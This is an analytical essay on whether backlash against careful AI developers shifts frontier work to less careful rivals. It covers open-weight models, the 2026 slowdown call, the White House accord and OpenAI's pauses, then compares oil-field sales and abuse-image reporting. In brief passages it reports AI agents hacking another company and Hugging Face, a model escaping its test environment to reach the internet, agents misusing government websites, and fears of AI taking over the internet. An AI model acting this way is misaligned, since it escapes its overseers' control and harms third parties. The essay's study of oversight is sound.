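Another reason for doubt is that open developers catch up by copying closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began with an advance by a closed developer. Competitors then worked out what the leader had done and copied it, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In each era, open developers matched the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era. But if the leader stops advancing, the followers eventually have nothing new to copy, and nobody would do some of the frontier work that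 the leader gives up.

An open release can still undo a decision to withhold a capability. DALL-E 2's restrictions delayed open access to similar capabilities by less than five months. If a careful developer keeps a dangerous model private and American open models match it nine months later, those nine months may be enough time to patch software or prepare a defense, but they aren't lasting protection.

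Customers can move much more easily than frontier research can. In a survey reported by Mozilla, half of the developers who use AI models use both open and closed ones, so many of Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers may already have an alternative set up. Open models are also cheaper. In one comparison cited by 凤凰网科技, a Chinese open model beat Claude Fable 5 at web design and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50. If customers leave a careful developer for open models, price is a more likely reason than anger, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from sales figures.

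Lambert finds that businesses adopt Western open models far more readily than equally good Chinese ones, so Muse Spark Open could attract much of this business. Because revenue pays for research, losing enough customers could eventually slow a careful developer. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests this hasn't happened yet.

### What Meta publishes about safety

Meta has published more about the safety of its closed Muse models than about its open ones. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and gives the evidence behind the decision to launch. For the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that, without safeguards, Meta could not rule out "high risk" abilities in either chemical and biological weapons or hacking. Meta relied on several layers of safeguards to reduce the risk. The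 Information named Muse Spark 1.1 as the model that broke into another company during the Irregular tests.

Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2. If so, people now have a model about as capable as 1.1, or more capable, on their own computers, where Meta can't monitor or block its use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training, tested it for the most severe risks and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published a model card the same day and promised a full evaluation report later. The announcement doesn't say whether fine-tuning can remove the safety training.

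In the model card, Meta recommends adding further guardrails, which responsible businesses may do but someone planning an attack won't. The license bans misuse, but Lambert expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. California's law may not have required Meta to publish anything about this model. Only 42 billion of the model's 816 billion parameters are active at a time, so by a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), it would need about 400 trillion tokens of training to pass the law's computing threshold. Developers usually report far fewer, though training after the main run also counts toward the threshold.

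Meta tested its smaller open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, less thoroughly. In the model card, Meta rates the risks as moderate or lower but marks the ratings for hacking and loss of control as "inferred", which suggests that it did not test those areas directly. Less thorough testing is easier to defend for a model designed to run on a laptop.

### Meta's change of course

For years Meta was the obvious example of a rich American company that might give away a frontier model. It published the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open source was the way forward for AI. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was the company's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

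Meta then partly reversed itself. In August it released Muse Glimmer and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, and Zuckerberg published an essay against leaving powerful AI to a few companies. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese developers. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company wouldn't say whether it would open the newer version 1.3.

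In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's policy now seems to be to sell access to its best model and give away an older one.

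Wang's explanation may be sincere, but Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its model weights closed, since a company can't charge much for access to a model that others can run for free. European law adds another reason, because the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork but not if they pose "systemic risk", a category that covers frontier models. Meta's stated reasons don't include public hostility.

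The American company best able to release the weights of a frontier model has decided not to, which makes it less likely that backlash will push work from a careful developer to a model that nobody can withdraw. Reflection or another startup could still release such weights if it caught up.

But Meta has also become a stronger rival as a closed developer. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta got a D+ in the July safety index, well below those three companies. A customer who leaves Anthropic in anger can now choose a nearly equal model from a company with much weaker safety practices. Meta also has the money to take up frontier research. Because Muse Wonder is closed, Meta can still monitor it, fix it or switch it off.

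## The September 2026 call to slow AI development, and who refused

Meta now has the models and the money to pick up frontier work that a more careful developer gives up, whether that developer is forced to slow down or chooses to. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they favored slowing down, so it is possible to check which of those companies did and whether anyone took advantage.

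### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards. The company dropped that promise in the policy's third version, published in late February 2026. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks every developer should take, and many of the most demanding are in the second group. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, such as the one METR criticized in October.

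Anthropic justified the change with the displacement argument. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

That may be right, but Anthropic gave little evidence for it. If its rivals were 20% more hazardous per unit of work, pausing alone would increase expected harm only if they took up more than 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the lost work. Customers might well move that much of their business to rivals, but research is less likely to shift to that extent. If OpenAI and Google are already training as fast as their chips allow, they can't take on Anthropic's share too unless they get its chips.

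### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had also worked at OpenAI, quit in a post on X. He called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). More prominent people had given similar warnings for years with little effect. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that this one spread because people had read about the attack on Hugging Face and had used AI agents themselves. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then dominated the news for a week.

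On September 11, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI favored an industry-wide slowdown coordinated with its rivals. He hinted that talks had begun and said he would have no problem telling investors that safety measures had cost them money.

The next day Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

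Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

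Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Much of the press coverage called the proposal a pause, which is much stronger than what he proposed.

### Who joined and who didn't

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) have endorsed a potential pause. Stock markets fell on the Monday as investors considered what a slowdown would do to the economy.

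The list of supporters is surprising because it includes the company with a failing safety grade, which had at least as much to gain as anyone from letting the others slow down first. But SpaceX didn't give up anything when Musk responded favorably, and neither did Google when it endorsed the call.

Meta and Nvidia didn't join. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", rejecting the premise that safety work needs extra time. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown across all of them would hurt it more than one that moved work from one customer to another. Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had also embraced open-weight models. Olson explains that supporters of such models feared new rules would give the leading closed developers too much power. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar argument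 in August.

President Trump resisted a slowdown, and Kahn writes that he "lashes out at Anthropic". Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Three other companies had endorsed the same idea, so he may have singled out Anthropic for starting the discussion. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic since the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in the winter, which explains his choice of target about as well.

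### Slowing down together

Companies can limit displacement by slowing down together, because then they can't take up each other's work. Suppose five developers each do 20 units of frontier work. If one cuts 10 units and the others take up 6 of them, the industry's total falls by only 4. If four cut 10 units each, the fifth would have to triple its output to replace all 40.

The company that stays out could still cancel the benefit of the cut. Suppose the four have a hazard of 1 per unit of work and the fifth has a hazard of 3. Expected harm starts at 80 + 60 = 140. If the four halve their work and the fifth does no extra, harm falls to 40 + 60 = 100. If the fifth doubles its work, harm rises to 40 + 120 = 160. The coordinated cut increases expected harm if the fifth company expands its work by more than two thirds. Few companies could grow that much in a few months, but a rich one might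 over several years.

American antitrust law is also an obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would require government support, and Kahn reports that Amodei thought an antitrust exemption might be necessary in some cases. An agreement between the companies would have kept a slowdown from moving work to a rival, but without the government's help they risked a lawsuit for making one.

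Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly argued that an agreement among the leading companies could preserve their lead. This is a fair concern about an agreement that sets quotas for each company, but it applies less to embedded evaluators, which would burden Anthropic too.

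### The White House agreement

On September 29 Trump met the executives at the White House, and six of them signed an accord with him. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and stop models from hacking, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop new models.

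Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. But Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, and Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation.

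| Company | Response to the call | Commitments | Known pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the call | Embedded evaluators, without waiting for others; the accord | None known |
| OpenAI | Favored a coordinated slowdown | The accord | August and September |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Favorable | The accord | None known |
| Google | Endorsed a potential pause | The accord | None known |
| Meta | Did not join | The accord | None known |
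| Nvidia | Did not join | The accord | None known |

The companies that stayed out of the slowdown signed the same accord as the company that proposed the slowdown, so on paper the accord burdens them all equally. In practice, a voluntary promise is the greatest burden for the companies that keep it. A company that hires a demanding auditor and acts on the findings will spend more time and money than one that hires a friendly auditor, and the announced terms don't penalize the second company.

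### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI is the only company known to have stopped some of its frontier training, and it first did so before Coxon resigned. On August 7 it announced that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached its safety framework's "critical" level for hacking. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI therefore suspended work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026).

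On August 18 OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that some of that work had since resumed. It was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company shifted resources toward safety.

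OpenAI did pause, as reported, but only part of its work, and most of what is known about the pause comes from OpenAI. Users quoted by 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards were good enough. They also suspected that safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that go badly.

The suspicion that the pause was just marketing is reasonable, but commercial pressure makes it less convincing. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons not to fall further behind. METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI later closed, so there was work to do during the pause.

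The safeguards also take up computing power continuously. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it watches. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitors everything can therefore do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of this work as a rival that monitors nothing. This disadvantage is modest for a company that can buy more chips, but every careful developer has it until its rivals monitor too.

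OpenAI seems to have paused again in September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge, describes a halt from September 20 after a model broke out of its test environment and reached the internet. The halt reportedly covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's top models. The page is a poor source, but an OpenAI spokesperson also told the Associated Press that month that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models.

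It is unclear how much of this was a response to backlash. OpenAI said it paused in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability, and both would have worried the company even without public criticism. By then state attorneys general and members of Congress were also asking questions, which must have made it easier for people inside OpenAI to argue for stopping. Accidents seem to have slowed OpenAI for some weeks, and outside pressure may have helped.

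### A late model or late research?

Companies kept releasing new models after the call. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September, when a watchdog group accused it of violating California's safety law by doing so. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open and introduced Muse Wonder. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. So two of the four companies that had endorsed a pause released stronger models within ten weeks.

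A model released in November may have finished most of its training before September, so these dates are weaker evidence against a slowdown than they seem. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. If a large training run takes six months to become a product, postponing one in August would leave a gap in releases around February 2027. Amodei had also written that under his proposal "progress will still seem fast".

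A company can delay a model's release without slowing its research, because it can still use the model to help build the next one. Anthropic announced Mythos in April without releasing it to the public, yet it had newer Mythos models ready by June. Amodei says AI's growing role in building AI is the main reason progress sped up, so holding back a release could protect the public from misuse while hardly slowing the company's research.

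To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know when each large training run started and stopped and how much computing it used. Companies rarely publish this information. Embedded evaluators could check it, which is the best argument for Amodei's first step, even though that step does not slow development by itself.

There is no public evidence that a rival took up the work OpenAI paused. If one did, it was probably Anthropic, which was already growing faster and has a slightly better safety grade, so the shift would do little harm.

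### Staff who leave

Researchers can also carry frontier work from one developer to another. 第一财经, the business outlet that published 刘's article, reported in August that Jeff Dean had left Google after nearly 27 years to found a startup with several other senior researchers. There is no sign that public hostility drove them out. But a new company like theirs has no safety record and would have only light duties under California's law in its early years, so a similar exit caused by backlash could do real damage.

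The September departures look different. Coxon objected to the work itself, so moving to a less careful company would have made little sense for him. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

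On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, asked others to do the same. His appeal was titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The displacement formula leaves out the main risk when safety researchers resign. The company probably still trains its next model on schedule, so there is no lost work for a rival to take up, but it may test that model less well. If the departures raise the hazard of the company's work by 5%, expected harm from that work rises by 5% even though none of it moves to a rival. The more influence safety staff have at a company, the larger this effect is.

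Coxon's case is the best evidence for Bengio's side. Had he stayed, as one employee among thousands, he could hardly have got two rival chief executives to discuss a slowdown in public. But a resignation gets attention partly because it is rare, and the fiftieth would get much less. Where people go also matters, because someone who leaves for an outside evaluator, a university or a government agency still helps make AI safer. METR, one such evaluator, has a small staff and could use the help.

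Other worried employees have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Amodei makes a general case for staying in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology. He adds that a reputation for good practices attracts recruits, and that other companies become more interested in those practices when candidates who turned them down explain why they chose Anthropic.

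That last claim is plausible, though Amodei has a stake in it and gives no figures. If he is right, staff who change companies can bring careful practices with them as well as their work, and a careful developer that no longer appeals to such people also loses some influence over its rivals.

Nobody has published a count of where the people who left went. None of those who resigned over safety is known to have joined a less careful developer, but a handful of famous cases is weak evidence about the engineers who leave quietly.

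### "Shut up and just build"

Politicians in Washington didn't reward the executives for their candor. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House advisers describe AI's leaders as a political liability. In Curi's words, even officials who support the industry wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products ... safely". Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Democrats were hardly friendlier, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign on the industry's political money and on data centers.

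Officials were also still angry that Anthropic had been late to report its models' actions on government websites. Amodei had attended the September meeting with Trump without mentioning the incidents. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

The two complaints are compatible. Officials wanted prompt reports of incidents and less talk about the end of the world. A company could satisfy them by reporting its failures to the government in private and saying nothing alarming in public. This would inform officials better, but voters would know less.

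OpenAI's agents had also interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. This was public by late September, but the White House announced its incident-reporting rule only after Anthropic's disclosure. Officials complained that Anthropic had reported late, so their harsher reaction to the company isn't clear evidence that they single out companies for being frank.

### Why few people trusted the warnings

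Anthropic warned of catastrophe in the same month it was preparing what investors expected to be the largest share sale in history. Olson thinks its leaders sincerely believe in the danger, but says that combining dire warnings with fundraising causes confusion. The tech investor Gavin Baker also called Amodei sincere, but said his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

Independent evaluators could confirm the danger, but Olson reports that critics distrust them too, because many safety organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or accept free use of the companies' models. Competitors might refuse to let METR, Amodei's suggested evaluator, into their offices because of its ties to Anthropic. Letting each company choose from several approved evaluators could solve this practical problem with the first step of his plan.

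Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised another objection, telling the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. If so, the warnings might protect a developer from backlash. They don't seem to have protected Anthropic or OpenAI. In October, the FTC demanded documents from both companies, and OpenAI faced eight new state lawsuits over harm to users.

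### Did speaking up help or hurt?

The evidence that Anthropic was punished is Trump's attack, Moreno's letter and the anonymous complaints. Anthropic is not known to have lost a customer over any of these, and none of them delayed a model. The FTC had already opened its inquiry, and the share sale went ahead in November. Anthropic did suffer political damage, but it was small for a company of that size.

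There is better evidence that the warnings changed policy a little. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies, two of which had not joined the call, agreed to outside audits. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Coxon, the Hugging Face attack and the approaching elections also added to the pressure for such changes, so the essay was not the only cause.

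Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among lawmakers two days after the essay, although a bipartisan group on the Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating with OpenAI's support. Anthropic had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, but it then made its position harder to follow by proposing a federal bill that would have done so. One of its senior policy officials later walked back parts of the bill. The company said it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them.

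In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law instead. His outline for the law includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. The companies have agreed to some version of the audits. The speed limits, which would bind Meta and any other developer that prefers not to slow down, still depend on Congress.

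## Evidence from other industries: oil-field sales and child-abuse-image reports

The AI cases cover only a handful of companies, mostly over two years, so they can't be used to calculate how much work moves or how much worse the new owner behaves. Two other industries have better data. Oil companies have sold thousands of fields while investors and campaigners pressed the largest companies to cut emissions, and satellites can measure what happens at a field after a sale. Technology companies report child abuse images on their services to one American organization, which publishes a count for each company. Those counts make it possible to compare how people treat companies that find many images with how they treat companies that find almost none.

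### Oil fields that change hands

An oil company under climate pressure can cut emissions at a field or sell it. Either choice lowers the company's reported emissions, but after a sale the field keeps operating under another owner.

*Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, examined 2,995 sales of oil and gas production assets worldwide from 2017 through 2021. They checked whether the buyer and the seller had each of four climate commitments. One of the four concerns flaring, which is burning off the gas that comes up with oil. Another is membership of a partnership whose members agree to measure their methane emissions directly.

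| Commitment | Deals away from committed companies | Deals toward them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net zero target | 155 | 71 | 2.2 |
| No routine flaring | 298 | 119 | 2.5 |
| Methane target | 211 | 88 | 2.4 |
| Membership of the methane partnership | 150 | 79 | 1.9 |

The largest of these flows, the 298 deals on flaring, makes up only 10% of the sample. In most deals, neither side had any commitment.

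The imbalance is also less striking than it looks, because listed companies sold to private ones about 1.6 times as often as private companies sold to listed ones (886 deals to 541 over the five years). Private buyers almost never had stronger commitments than listed sellers, so some of the imbalance in the table may just be big companies selling old fields, as they always have.

The researchers also labeled companies by their commitments as of early 2022, regardless of when each deal took place, so a company that adopted a net zero target in 2021 counts as committed even for a field it sold in 2017. This is a sensible way to find out who runs the fields now, but a bad way to find out whether a commitment led to a sale.

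### What happened after the sales

A sale does damage only if the buyer runs the field worse than the seller would have. Malek and colleagues looked at three sales in detail, and the clearest example is the sale of the Umuechem field in Nigeria. The field had almost no routine flaring from 2013 on under Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni. After they sold it to a private Nigerian operator in January 2021, flaring rose to around 4.1 million cubic feet a week.

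The two Texas cases are weaker. In one, the oil company Apache sold about 2,100 wells, 859 of them inactive, to a small operator called Slant. At its average rate over the previous ten years, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug the inactive wells, but a small company's past rate is a poor guide to what it will do after a purchase that size. In the other, the study's heading is "significantly higher flaring", but its own figures show that flaring held steady at the sold wells while it fell 38% across the surrounding basin. The seller was also not a careful operator, since it had been flaring far more than similar producers before the deal.

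The researchers say the three cases are not representative. They also treat every sale from a listed company to a private one as a risk, but Bellon (2021) gives some reason to doubt this. He found that oil and gas firms under private equity ownership used toxic chemicals 70% less on average and that their satellite-measured carbon dioxide emissions fell by half, though the effects varied considerably.

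The best test of the whole process comes from North and West Africa. In *Filling the Governance Gap* (2024), Samuel Chang, Hans Christensen and Andrew McKinley used satellites to measure flaring at oil blocks (areas leased for drilling) held or sold by companies that had signed a World Bank pledge to end routine flaring by 2030. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* (2025), flaring fell by 41% within three years at the blocks the signers kept and rose by nearly 167% at the blocks they sold to companies that hadn't signed. But the signers sold only 8% of their holdings, and only 6% went to non-signers.

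Suppose the signers start with 100 blocks that all flare equally. If they keep 92 and cut flaring there by 41%, sell 2 to each other with no change in flaring, and sell 6 to non-signers who flare 167% more, total flaring falls from 100 to about 72. Sales to non-signers would have to reach roughly a fifth of all blocks to cancel out the improvement. The Nigerian sales that made the newspapers did harm, but they were a small part of what the pressured companies did.

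The figure for sold blocks is shaky because it rests on very few sales. ECGI's *Do corporate climate pledges actually clean up oil operations in Africa* counts 11 sales and puts the rise at 153%, while the abstract of another version puts it at 70%. All the versions find a net reduction. They also find that signers won fewer new blocks, a form of displacement that a list of sales would miss. More sales have followed. In the year after Shell sold its onshore Nigerian business to the local group Renaissance, daily flaring rose at 10 of the 13 blocks where satellites detected any.

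None of this proves that the pledge worked. It was voluntary and carried no penalty, and better equipment for capturing gas may have led the companies to flare less anyway.

### Did pressure cause the sales?

Malek and colleagues can't answer this. They list eight common reasons for selling a field, and most have nothing to do with the climate, such as paying off debt or raising dividends. Shell has called asset sales "a key part of our efforts" to reach net zero. That is probably as close as a company will come to admitting that climate pressure influenced its sales, but it doesn't show which fields Shell would have kept without the pressure.

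The strongest evidence on motive comes from factories and other industrial plants. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), Duchin, Gao and Xu studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. When a company had a public environmental incident, such as a fine or a wave of criticism, its chance of selling a polluting plant rose by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4% to 2.7%. Incidents had no such effect on sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals, so the result is harder to explain as companies in trouble selling whatever they can.

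The buyers were under less scrutiny than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 4.8 points more likely to have had no environmental incident before the deal. The plants stayed in the United States, so this is displacement within one country, to companies under less pressure.

But Duchin and colleagues also found that the plants polluted as much after the sale as before. In the earlier formula, expected harm doesn't change when all the work moves to an equally hazardous owner. The sellers still gained, because their environmental ratings rose and the government was less likely to take action against them. They were also companies with a recent scandal, not a record of unusual care. The study therefore supports the idea that pressure moves activity to less visible owners, but not that those owners are worse.

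Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found something similar among large, mainly European companies after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In an earlier version of the paper, these companies' likelihood of selling polluting assets rose by 9 percentage points relative to less visible listed companies. The companies moved an estimated 369 million tons of emissions to other owners, but much of that left Europe, so the study is weaker evidence about movement within a country.

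Even without public backlash, companies have reasons to sell assets to worse owners. A rich company that sells an old oil or gas well may escape the cost of closing it, and if the small buyer goes bankrupt, the public pays. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after a transfer than one that had stayed with its owner, and wells transferred to small firms did especially badly.

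### Facebook's millions and Apple's hundreds

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but not to look for it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. Its yearly lists include these totals:

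| Year | Facebook and Meta's other services | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15.9 million | 205 |
| 2020 | 20.3 million | 265 |
| 2021 | 26.9 million | 160 |
| 2022 | 27.2 million | 234 |
| 2023 | 30.7 million | 267 |

In 2023 Meta filed about 115,000 reports of child-abuse images for every one from Apple, mostly because Meta scans for known images and Apple largely doesn't. Meta also has more users, and people share pictures on Facebook more than they do in a storage service, but neither difference explains a gap that large. Google, which stores people's photos as Apple does but scans for known images, filed about 1.5 million reports that year.

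Some news outlets treated the totals as a measure of guilt. In October 2020 Sky News reported in a headline that Facebook was responsible for 94% of the 69 million child abuse images that American technology companies had reported. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook was the most dangerous place on the internet for children and that an iPhone was almost completely safe. The New York Times did better in 2019, reporting both that Facebook had a large share and that Apple did not scan its cloud storage.

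The totals are a poor measure of abuse even for one company. NCMEC's *Data Insights* page says that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are. Facebook examined its reports from October and November 2020 and found that over 90% of the content was the same as, or very similar to, material it had already reported. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the content.

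Facebook then got bad press for the opposite reason. In December 2023 it began encrypting private messages by default, so that only the sender and recipient could read them and Facebook could no longer scan them. According to the NZ Herald, incidents reported to NCMEC by all companies fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the most likely reason. This second criticism is stronger than the first, because a lower count after a company stops looking is not evidence that children are safer.

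Filing many reports does not satisfy officials either. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Meta, TikTok and xAI, which together filed over 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total, according to his office. NCMEC had complained that some of these companies left out basic information such as a user's location. The complaint is fair, since police can do little with a report that doesn't help them find anyone. According to The Record, NCMEC also said that companies like to boast about their totals. Still, a company that files almost no reports has few that anyone can criticize, and Apple was not one of the eight.

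### Apple's detection plan

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that iPhone software would start comparing photos about to be uploaded to Apple's cloud storage with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee would check them and report the user to NCMEC.

The reaction was much fiercer than anything Apple had faced for filing 265 reports a year. Privacy groups objected that governments could force Apple to search for other pictures, such as political ones. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the matching software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint, and more than 90 civil society groups had asked Apple to give up the plan. Apple postponed it after four weeks and dropped it in December 2022.

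The critics had a serious point about surveillance, and some would say that Apple was being more careful when it encrypted people's photos than when it proposed to scan them. But other companies had scanned photos on their own servers for about a decade with far less protest. A cautious executive would have concluded from Apple's experience that doing nothing was safer than announcing a precaution.

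That lesson held for about three years. In 2024 the British children's charity NSPCC found that police in England and Wales had recorded 337 offenses involving Apple's services and child abuse images in a single year, more than Apple had reported worldwide in 2023.

In August 2024 lawyers sued Apple on behalf of a nine-year-old girl who said strangers had used its cloud service to send her abuse videos and get her to make her own. In December a woman whose abuser had photographed her as a small child brought a class action on behalf of up to 2,680 victims, with potential damages of more than $1.2 billion. She argued that Apple had designed a way to find such images and then failed to use it. In February 2026 West Virginia sued Apple, citing the low number of reports it made and a 2020 internal message in which an Apple executive called the company the greatest platform for distributing such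 material.

So reporting little can also bring pressure. It came later than the headlines about Facebook, but a $1.2 billion lawsuit is a much larger threat than a bad headline. As in the cases against xAI and Character.AI, victims could sue without waiting for the company to publish anything. The withdrawn plan also weakened Apple's position, since it showed that the company knew about the problem and believed it could do something. A developer that announces a safeguard and then drops it may be in more legal trouble than one that never considered it.

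### Which companies activists choose

Headlines and lawsuits about two companies can't show whether activists generally prefer respectable targets. Sociologists have tested this on larger samples.

Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, when campaigners were attacking the industry over sweatshops. They searched trade journals for protests against each company and compared the targets with the rest. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) reports that nearly all the companies could have been accused of profiting from sweatshops, but activists went after only a small subset. Large size, a prominent brand and a good corporate reputation each made a company more likely to become a target, while heavy use of foreign factories made little difference. Bartley said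 companies with all three traits were "nearly guaranteed" to be targeted.

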